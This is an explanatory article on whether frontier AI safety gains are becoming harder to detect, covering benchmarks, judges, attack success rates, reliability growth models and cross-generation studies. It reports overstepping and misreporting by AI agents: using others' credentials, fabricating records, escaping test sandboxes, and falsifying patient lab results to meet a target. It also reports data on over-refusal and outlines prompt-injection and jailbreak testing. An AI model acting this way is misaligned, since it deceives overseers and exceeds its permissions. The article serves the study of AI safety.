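# Whether gains in frontier AI safety become harder to detect with standard measures

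## What counts as a safety gain and how it is usually measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. At the end of 2026, they include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. People use them to write software, do research and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, but the same abilities can help someone break into a network or plan a fraud. Frontier AI safety is the work of making such harms rarer and less severe. The companies that build the models do most of this work and much of the measurement. With each new model, they publish figures comparing its behaviour with its predecessor's. Some of these comparisons now show little difference. Safety work may have stopped making models safer, or the tests may no longer detect the improvements. Judging which explanation is right requires knowing what goes into the figures.

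OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as layers of safety work. Alignment here means training the model itself to behave as its developer intends. Chatbots were traditionally trained either to help fully or to refuse outright. OpenAI noted in its GPT-5 system card that this can make them brittle when a prompt hides the user's intent, so it moved to "safe completions", answers that help as far as the safety policy allows.

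Blocking safeguards are filters around the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some risky topics to a less capable model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. Monitoring looks for misuse in conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation right after replying. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Security covers theft and escape. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both the protection of model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and sandboxing, which means running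 the model in a closed-off computer environment. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without filters or monitoring.

The *failure rate* is the share of test cases, or of real uses, in which a model does something it should not. A *safety gain* is a real fall in the frequency or severity of harmful behaviour under stated conditions, whether or not any test shows it. The same model can have different failure rates under different conditions. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where standing instructions restate safety rules, than through the programming interface without those instructions. Changing the instructions can therefore produce a safety gain without changing the model.

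Gains can also be measured in absolute or proportional terms. A fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% is an *absolute gain* of one percentage point and a *proportional gain* of one half. Progress can appear to be slowing by one measure but not by the other.

### The standard measures

A *safety benchmark* is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare how safely models behave. In a refusal benchmark, the prompts are requests that a model should not fulfil, such as instructions for making a drug. A *judge* labels each of the model's answers safe or unsafe, and the score is the percentage labelled safe. The judge may be a person or a program, but increasingly it is another language model, because people cannot read so many transcripts. Model judges can mislabel answers. In its account of Anthropic's advice on testing, Business Standard gives the example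 of a judge that passes a response because it includes a warning, even though it also includes the harmful information.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on such a benchmark and be useless. Developers therefore also measure *over-refusal*, which is how often a model turns down harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Neither number means much alone. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from general caution. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures, handling unsafe requests more safely and making fewer needless refusals.

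In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% rely mainly or solely on the proportion of passes and failures, and that 81% test only risks their makers had already defined. Just 36 distinguish between degrees of harm. The rest cannot show whether failures have become less severe. If a new model fails as often as the old one but its failures do far less damage, its pass/fail score will be the same.

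An *attack success rate* is the share of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. Many of these attempts are jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's training. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted an academic test, StrongReject, by inserting known jailbreaks into requests for disallowed content and running the answers through its usual graders. It first removed the examples on which all its models, even the old GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because a test that every model passes (a saturated test) cannot be used to rank them. In another type of attack, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else.

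An attack success rate is close to meaningless without the test conditions. VentureBeat cited an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a constrained coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Conversation length also affects the results. Cisco tested a group of models and found success rates between 2.19% and 64.91% for single messages, and between 7.89% and 88.30% when the attacker could continue the conversation. The ranking of the models also changed.

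In agent tests, evaluators give a model tools and a task, then record what it does rather than what it writes. The model works in a simulated workplace or computer system, often with a prohibition that stands between it and its goal, and the score is the share of runs in which it oversteps. Anthropic, for example, built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by going outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Each successor lowered the failure rate by about 18 percentage points, but Mythos 5.1 removed a little under half of the failures and Mythos 5.2 removed about 85% of those that remained. Any further improvement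 on this test can be at most 3.1 points.

Automated behavioural audits are more open-ended than a fixed list of tasks. The developer instructs another AI system, the auditor, to find ways in which the model misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditors that alter the task or the environment, watch the response and adapt the next attempt. Among other things, they have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. An audit produces transcripts. A judge may then rate each one for traits such as deception, or the developer may count confirmed findings. These counts are hard to compare across models because a better auditor finds more. When an audit exposes a gap in OpenAI's existing tests, the company builds a fixed test from the finding and uses it to compare models.

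### What a system card shows

Developers publish most of these figures in a *system card*, a document released with a new model that describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes the standard safety results as "broadly comparable" to those of the previous model, Claude Opus 5. That phrase covers the results for single requests and longer conversations in the table below. The row on agents comes from a separate group of tests in the same card.

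| What goes in | What comes out | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Share of harmless responses | Slightly lower than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances |
| Harmful conversations over several turns | How appropriately the model responds throughout | Better than Opus 5 on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and on influence operations |
| Malicious requests to the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in production | Share refused | Lowest of the models that Anthropic evaluated |

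The share of harmless responses fell slightly and the results for longer conversations were mixed, although the summary phrase suggests no change. The phrase doesn't cover the agent tests, where Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often and helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of any model in the comparison. A greater readiness to help probably explains both results. Whether that makes the model less safe depends on how much damage the additional malicious requests it helps with could do once the production safeguards are back on, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

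In an older card, from August 2025, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The failure rate therefore fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, which is only about 1.5 percentage points but a 55% reduction. Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests and Opus 4 refused 0.05%, but the margins of error were wider than the difference, so these figures do not establish which model over-refuses more.

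Readers cannot simply compare successive cards to find a trend. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those it originally published. Developers also choose the tests, and outsiders have had limited means of checking. Some independent testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). This may be changing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

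### Three claims that a flat score cannot separate

People who say that safety progress is levelling off may be making any of three claims. To see how these differ, suppose a model gives a bad answer to 8% of harmful requests, and a year of safety work cuts this to 4%, raising its score from 92 to 96.

The claim may mean that *safety is improving more slowly*. For example, the same effort might next year cut the failure rate only from 4% to 3.6%. The score would then rise from 96 to just 96.4 because there was little further improvement to measure.

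Safety may also be improving at the same pace while the score moves less. Suppose the failure rate halves every year, from 4% to 2%, then 1%, then 0.5%. The score rises from 96 to 98, 99 and 99.5. On a benchmark of 400 prompts, the last step reduces the number of bad answers from four to two, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The yearly improvement shrinks in percentage points but stays constant as a proportion of the previous year's failure rate. For someone counting victims, percentage points matter, multiplied by the number of times people use the model. If use doubles each year while the failure rate halves, the number of failures stays the same. Claims that progress has or has not slowed should therefore specify the unit.

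The remaining claim is that *the score changes, or stays flat, for reasons other than safety*. For example, the judge may have become stricter, or the developer may have replaced easy prompts with hard ones. One of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models scored below its predecessor on the filtered StrongReject test, and OpenAI found that some of the apparent errors were the grader's. Such factors can lower a score, raise it, or cancel out a real gain almost exactly.

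Unchanged scores on safety tests can have several explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. In his commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign of losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow. His inference depends on that expectation, which the card gives some support: GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. But the results would also be similar if the models had improved in ways these tests do not measure, and the reported similarity is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

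When a developer calls a model safer than the one before, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built", according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). Anthropic uses those scores to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards go with it and what its safety researchers work on next. A research director who believes that returns from current methods have really fallen should move money to new ones, but if returns are steady and only the scores have stalled, the money should go to better tests instead.

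The same uncertainty affects the debate on whether to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up that debate in a September 2026 essay on the pace of frontier AI development. Part of the case for slowing down is that it gives safety work time to catch up. On that argument, the value of a year's delay depends on how much a year of work improves safety. Economic models of safety research also depend on this quantity.

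## Why early fixes produce the largest measured gains

An AI model can fail in several distinct ways, called *failure modes*, each with its own frequency. For example, the same model might explain how to make a drug to anyone who claims to be a nurse, obey instructions hidden in a web page, and invent a source when it can't find one. If no bad answer belongs to two modes at once, the model's overall failure rate is the sum of their frequencies. Similarly, the software blog Shape of Code treats the reports of each fault as a separate random process, and the reports of all faults together as another.

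Developers tend to fix common failure modes first, even without planning to, because those are the ones they see. In 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, a mode with a frequency of 0.5% will almost certainly appear at least once, while one with a frequency of 0.01% has about a one in ten chance. Early fixes therefore reduce the total failure rate more than later ones. Whether this causes a real slowdown in measured gains depends on how the frequencies are distributed.

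### Two ways for gains to shrink

Suppose each round of safety work halves the failure rate, from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. The first round lowers the rate by 8 percentage points and the last by only 1, although each removes the same proportion of the remaining failures. Progress appears to slow because it is measured in percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the failure rate falls in a straight line.

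Suppose a model has five common failure modes, with rates of 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, and a hundred rare ones at 0.01% each, for a total failure rate of 16.5%. Each fix removes one mode, starting with the most common.

| Fixes or rounds so far | Failure rate if each round halves it | Failure rate with five common and a hundred rare modes | Share of remaining failures that the latest fix removed in the five-and-a-hundred case |
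|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16.5% | |
| 1 | 8% | 8.5% | 48% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.5% | 47% |
| 3 | 2% | 2.5% | 44% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.95% | 1% |

The first five fixes reduce the total failure rate from 16.5% to 1%, but the next five reduce it only to 0.95%. The first fix alone removes nearly half of all failures, while getting from 1% to 0.5% would take fifty more fixes, so returns in this case fall in both absolute and proportional terms.

 

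For the first five fixes, the two failure rates stay half a percentage point apart, a gap that a test of ordinary size could hardly detect at the start. So testers can't tell from a good early record which case applies. Whether failures repeat is a better clue. After five fixes in the second case, testers still see a failure about once in every 100 prompts, but nearly every one is of a kind they haven't seen before.

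Both cases also assume that every fix takes the same effort, which understates the effort later fixes take. If developers need ten examples of a failure to train it away, they can get them with about 125 random prompts for the mode that occurs on 8% of prompts, but would need about 100,000 for a single mode that occurs on 0.01%.

### Reliability growth models

Engineers met this problem long before language models. They test a machine, repair whatever fails and test it again, and they want to know how fast it is improving. In 1962 J. T. Duane published failure data from several systems under development, the origin of what ReliaWiki's *Duane Model* describes. If n(t) is the number of failures in the first t hours of testing, the model is

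n(t) / t = k × t^(−α)

where k is a constant. This is a power law, and on a graph with two logarithmic axes it makes a straight line that slopes downward. The exponent α is the steepness of that slope. According to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, typical industrial values lie between 0.3 and 0.6.

The exponent determines how much more testing each further improvement requires. Halving the failure rate takes about ten times as much total testing at an exponent of 0.3, four times as much at 0.5, and about three times as much at 0.6. Going from 16% to 1% requires four halvings, so at an exponent of 0.5 it would take 256 times the testing that produced the 16% figure. If a team tests at a constant pace, the percentage reduction in the failure rate will therefore get smaller in each successive period.

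NIST gives an example of a test with ten failures in 1,500 hours. Three came in the first 43 hours and only two in the last 700. The estimated exponent is 0.52, and the estimated time between failures at the end of the test is 310 hours. The 80% confidence interval runs from 158 to 549 hours, so the current failure rate is uncertain by a factor of more than three even though the trend is clear.

That interval comes from the Crow-AMSAA model, a statistical version of Duane's model that Larry Crow developed at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. It treats failures as random events whose expected rate follows the power law. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* notes that the model is for tracking reliability within one phase of testing, not across phases. A new AI model has new training and new abilities, so it looks more like a new phase than a continuation of the old one.

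The power law also implies that the failure rate approaches zero with enough testing. In *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* (2022), NASA engineer Harry Jones objects that reliability usually stops growing once the failure rate is low enough, leaving a low constant rate from rare or uncorrectable failures. His alternative adds a constant to the falling curve. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, also from NASA, applies a two-phase model of this kind to 14 data sets. Nine show early growth followed by a substantial final failure rate, and four show no growth. The growth period typically includes just six failures.

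This resembles the case with five common failure modes and a hundred rare ones. But Jones describes the remaining failures as acceptable, so the floor may partly reflect a decision to stop repairing. It doesn't prove that more work would have achieved nothing.

### Adams's study of IBM software

How closely real systems resemble that case depends on how unevenly failures are spread across their faults. The best-known evidence is Ed Adams's 1984 study of faults in IBM software. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) summarises the study as finding that about 2% of faults caused most of the observed failures, and that a third of all faults caused failures so rarely that for practical purposes they never did.

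Adams studied whether customers should install fixes before the bugs caused them trouble. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of frequent defects, which appeared early in the software's life. After hundreds of months of use, the typical customer seemed better off waiting for a problem before installing a fix, because fixes could introduce new errors.

The evidence is old and limited. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny, though it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had usage figures because it charged by machine use. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether a fault that seldom appears is rare or the program is just seldom run.

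### Where the analogy with AI models fails

A language model's behaviours all depend on the same weights, so one change in training can affect many failure modes at once, whereas a conventional bug sits in particular lines of code. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that what it calls biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time. It hypothesised that the cause was updated training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. If a change like that halved every rare failure mode in the second case, it would have the same effect as fifty separate fixes.

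Shared weights also make repairs risky. As Littlewood and Strigini (2000) point out in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, reliability growth models tend to assume that repairs succeed, so they don't account for fixes that introduce new faults. The UK nuclear industry instead treats any changed program as a new one whose reliability must be demonstrated from scratch. Hatton cites experiments in which one in seven corrections was itself faulty. Suppose that this rate holds for AI models, and that a faulty fix creates a new failure mode at 0.1%. Fixing the 8% mode would still greatly reduce the failure rate, but fixing a 0.01% mode would raise it on average, because each fix adds an expected 0.014 percentage points of new failures.

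How often a failure occurs depends on how people use the model. An attacker who finds a prompt that triggers a failure seen in only 0.01% of test requests can reuse the prompt and share it. If 1% of all requests then contain that prompt and it always works, it adds a percentage point to the failure rate. Ordinary use changes too. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) studied a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of conditions that triggered its faults changed over time.

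New uses can also bring new failures. One study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A developer could fix many failures in a model that works alone and still face new ones when customers run it in teams.

### When the rare failures are the worst

So far every failure has counted the same. Suppose instead that each failure in the five common modes causes one unit of harm, and each failure in the rare modes causes 1,000. In 10,000 uses, the common modes produce 1,550 failures and 1,550 units of harm, while the rare modes produce 100 failures and 100,000 units of harm.

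With these weights, fixing all five common modes cuts the failure rate by 94% but the harm by only 1.5%. The next five fixes barely change the failure rate, yet they prevent 5,000 units of harm, more than three times as much as the first five together. Each fix therefore prevents more harm, on average, after the failure rate has levelled off. The largest mode is 800 times as common as a rare one, so fixing a rare mode prevents more harm than fixing the largest whenever a rare failure does more than 800 times as much harm.

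Many rare failures are probably trivial, but testing filters out some kinds of severe failure more easily than others. *Persistent Software Errors* observes that developers catch blatantly catastrophic errors quickly and cheaply, while errors that survive into operation may be quite expensive, mostly because they leave the product inoperable or unsafe. Anthropic had a similar experience with the cybersecurity incidents. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope.

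### Could automated research keep returns from falling?

The case for falling returns depends on the assumptions that people fix failure modes one at a time and that the effort per fix doesn't drop. General training methods could invalidate the first assumption, and automation the second. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that, with minimal human help, lowers failure rates on problems such as political bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). In August 2026, Anthropic published a broader experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a narrower claim that fits the evidence better.

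The experiment covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, the researchers chose a small open model and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on it in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received the model's scores. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents knew which benchmarks were used for scoring but never saw the test questions. A monitor blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour, and a separate check disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

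Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

When the score is the share of safe answers, the proportional gain is the fraction of failures removed. A rise from 60% to 94% closes 85% of the gap to a perfect score, because failures fall from 40% to 6%. The researchers combined the gains on three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve on even one of them.

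In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception they averaged 85%, while proposals from six human researchers averaged 20%. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The humans had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. More convincingly, the top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

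The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the human researchers. If an agent achieved as much in an hour as a researcher, fifty automated fixes would cost about a third more than one human fix, and fixing a long list of rare failures would be much more affordable.

But the study didn't test rare failures. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 5% and 90%, so that there was room to improve. On benchmarks that score the share of safe answers, the untrained model therefore failed at least 10% of the time. In the second worked case, one or two fixes still remove most of the failures at that stage. The researchers acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves the agents with nothing to optimise. They propose training a model to predict such failures and building tests automatically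 from a few examples.

Results on whether the fixes generalise are also mixed. When the agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. The agents found fixes that generalised when they worked on several different benchmarks, but someone has to build those benchmarks first.

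The gains also show signs of flattening. For two of the failures, the researchers took methods from different points in the rankings and audited them with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On prompt injection, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the top-ranked one 2.1. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the mid-ranked one. The models may have learned all they can from the benchmarks, or models this small may have little room left to improve. Returns may also be steady on a logarithmic scale and only look flat on a linear one, as in the first worked case. Chen and colleagues say that testing four methods for each of two failures isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

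Cheap experiments also depend on quick feedback. Some harder failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days, and observing them reliably could take many long runs. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that safety might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that when results are hard to check, automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model.

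## Safety scores across successive models

If returns on safety work are falling, each generation of models should remove a smaller share of its predecessor's failures than the one before it did. Checking this requires scores for at least three successive models, because detecting a slowdown means comparing two changes in the failure rate, and two models give only one.

Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the failure rates of three successive models. The first step leaves a fraction f₂/f₁ of the failures and the second leaves f₃/f₂. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives

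bend = (f₁ × f₃) / f₂²

The bend is 1 if both steps removed the same proportion of failures, in which case the failure rates form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A bend above 1 means improvement slowed, and a bend below 1 means it sped up. If the models were released at uneven intervals, the comparison should use yearly rates instead.

The line can also bend by chance. Suppose three models fail on 160, 80 and 60 of 1,000 prompts. The first step leaves half of the failures and the second leaves three quarters, so the bend is 0.75/0.5, or 1.5. But its 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, which includes 1, the value for a straight line. With the same failure rates on 2,000 prompts, the interval would be about 1.05 to 2.15, which narrowly excludes 1 and so would establish a slowdown.

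Safety scores can be compared across successive models only if the test, the judge and the settings stay the same. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, measures how much more often models give unsafe answers when someone attacks them. The increase was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns against treating the smaller increase as direct evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges all differ between the versions. The new version includes several large models that attacks barely affected, which lowered the average.

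### The trend across the industry

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of improvement. The researchers put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether the responses violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The average failure rate was 54.4%, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

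The models were released between January 2024 and April 2026, and the newer ones tended to fail less often. The Spearman correlation between release date and failure rate, which compares how the models rank on each, was −0.612. A value of −1 would mean that every model failed less often than all the older ones, and 0 would mean no such tendency. The correlation was −0.403 among proprietary models and −0.463 among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The overall correlation is stronger than either, probably because the proprietary models were much safer and generally newer.

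A rank correlation can't show whether progress slowed, because it uses only the order of the results. Failure rates of 80%, 40%, 20% and 10% across four successive models would give a correlation of −1, and so would rates of 80%, 40%, 39% and 38%. Nakao and Takemoto also fitted a regression to 45 open-weight models. With model size held constant, the odds of a violation roughly halved for each standard deviation later a model was released. But the regression fits a single effect for the whole period, so it can't reveal a slowdown either.

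Greater caution doesn't explain the overall trend. The researchers wrote a harmless version of every instruction and found no correlation across the 72 models between failing on harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. Among Claude models, however, those with the fewest violations tended to refuse harmless instructions most often, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them. Some of Claude's improvement may therefore come from general caution.

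The test has other weaknesses. GPT models wrote nearly all the instructions and judged the responses, and the researchers checked only 45 responses by hand. The instructions were plain requests, so the results are little evidence of how models handle deliberate attacks.

The evidence conflicts on whether newer models resist attacks better. *JailMeter* (2026) describes a test of 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, all with the same judge. Attack success rates fell for newer models, most clearly within each family. But *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, cites an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently make them more robust.

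One measure even got much worse for a time. In *DeepSight*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 14 models, partly on how well they resisted being induced to manipulate people. Models from 2024 and early 2025 behaved safely in about 30–33% of cases. Most models from mid-to-late 2025 did so in only 1–5%. Two models from December 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored higher again, at 23% and 28%.

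The fall in scores is weak evidence that any one developer's models got worse, because most of the points on the timeline come from different developers. The fall also coincides with the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models averaged 11.6% on the test, compared with around 30% for the others. The fall may therefore be due more to a change in the mix of models than to comparable models becoming less safe.

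OpenAI is one of the few developers with an older and a newer model in the data. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the manipulation score fell from 33.3% to 23.3%, while the score on a test of deception rose from 75.6% to 95.0%. GPT-5.2 did better on four of the nine tests that make up the overall score and worse on the other five. The overall score barely changed, from 73.6% to 73.1%, even though some of its components moved by ten points or more in opposite directions.

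### Changes within product lines

Even a strong industry trend doesn't guarantee that the next version of a particular product will be safer. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), from McGill University and five other institutions, tested nine product lines with ODCV-Bench, which they describe in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and its revised version compares models from 2026 with their 2025 predecessors.

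ODCV-Bench puts an agent under pressure to meet a performance target. In one of its 40 scenarios, a clinical trial needs 50 patients a day but only 30 are eligible. One model made up the shortage by changing the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients. Each scenario has two versions, one with an order to meet the target and one with only an incentive to meet it, so a model normally completes 80 runs. Four judge models rate each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median of 3 or more counts as a failure. When one of the judges is being tested, only the other three rate its runs.

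| Product line | Versions | Failure rate | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% to 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% to 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% to 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% to 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% to 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
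| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% to 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% to 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% to 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% to 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

Failure rates fell in five model lines and rose in four, about the split expected by chance. Only the increases for Grok and GPT are too large to be explained by sampling error, and GPT's failure rate more than tripled. Average severity clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro, but the drops in their failure rates could be chance, so pass/fail scores alone would not have been enough to detect these three gains.

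The scenarios are synthetic, each model attempted each version only once, and no human checked the judges' ratings. The results also cover only two models per line, which is too few to show a slowdown. Adding a third Claude Opus model wouldn't change that, because the failure rate for Claude Opus on this test has already reached zero.

### Gemma and Claude under attack

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Mitra used a program that evolves a varied collection of attacks against each model, and ran it three times per model from different random starting points. The average attack success rate was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. A comparison of only two successive generations could therefore suggest that safety was deteriorating (Gemma 2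 to 3) or improving fast (Gemma 3 to 4).

All three runs on Gemma 3 gave higher rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. Two of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three separate the high results completely from the low ones, so chance would produce such a split one time in ten. The first version of the paper claimed significance because of a software error. In a November 2026 revision, Mitra withdrew the claim and stopped counting harmless answers as successful attacks. The rates fell by half or more, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

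The judge was a small model, and of the 46 audited responses it had labelled harmful, a larger model confirmed only 34. The Gemma models grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, and Gemma 3 was the first that could process images. Either change might have affected the models' safety, and Mitra had no access to the training details that could settle the question.

The program searched for new attacks on each model. When Mitra reused the attacks evolved against Gemma 3 on Gemma 4, 2.4% succeeded, compared with 12.3% of those evolved against Gemma 4 itself. A tester who reused only the old attacks would have put Gemma 4's failure rate at about a fifth of what a new search found.

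Anthropic's models show a similar reversal. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. An attacking model used two methods to seek answers to each of 7,826 harmful requests, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model tested. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful. The success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

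But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5, using a newer attacking model that may have been stronger. He considers the direction of the change in score defensible but not its size, and he has not retested Fable 5 with the newer attacker. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. If two are enough, Opus 4.8 ranks as the least safe of the three models. Fable 5 is the safest at every threshold.

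Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It replied to only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among the attempts that got a reply, the method that refines its prompt over several steps succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. On that method, the apparent gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 came almost entirely from Fable 5 replying less often. The differences remained for the other method, which rewords the request once and succeeded on 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of answered attempts, in the same model order.

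### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from which behaviours researchers chose to test. A more capable model may be better at recognising harmful instructions, which it must do to refuse them, but greater capability also helps an agent find ways to cheat on a performance target. Li and colleagues saw this second effect when they compared a small and a large version of OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss. In 12.5% of runs, the small version behaved safely and the large one did not. The large version was more likely to read the source code of its tools and exploit what it found there. A less capable agent can therefore look safe because it never discovers the shortcut. However, the pattern did not hold for Qwen, where the larger of two models did better.

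In the robot test, the failure rate fell consistently with release date for Claude and GPT, but less clearly for Gemini and Qwen. GPT thus improved on plain harmful instructions, but in the other study it got worse under pressure to meet a target. The two studies didn't compare the same pair of GPT versions.

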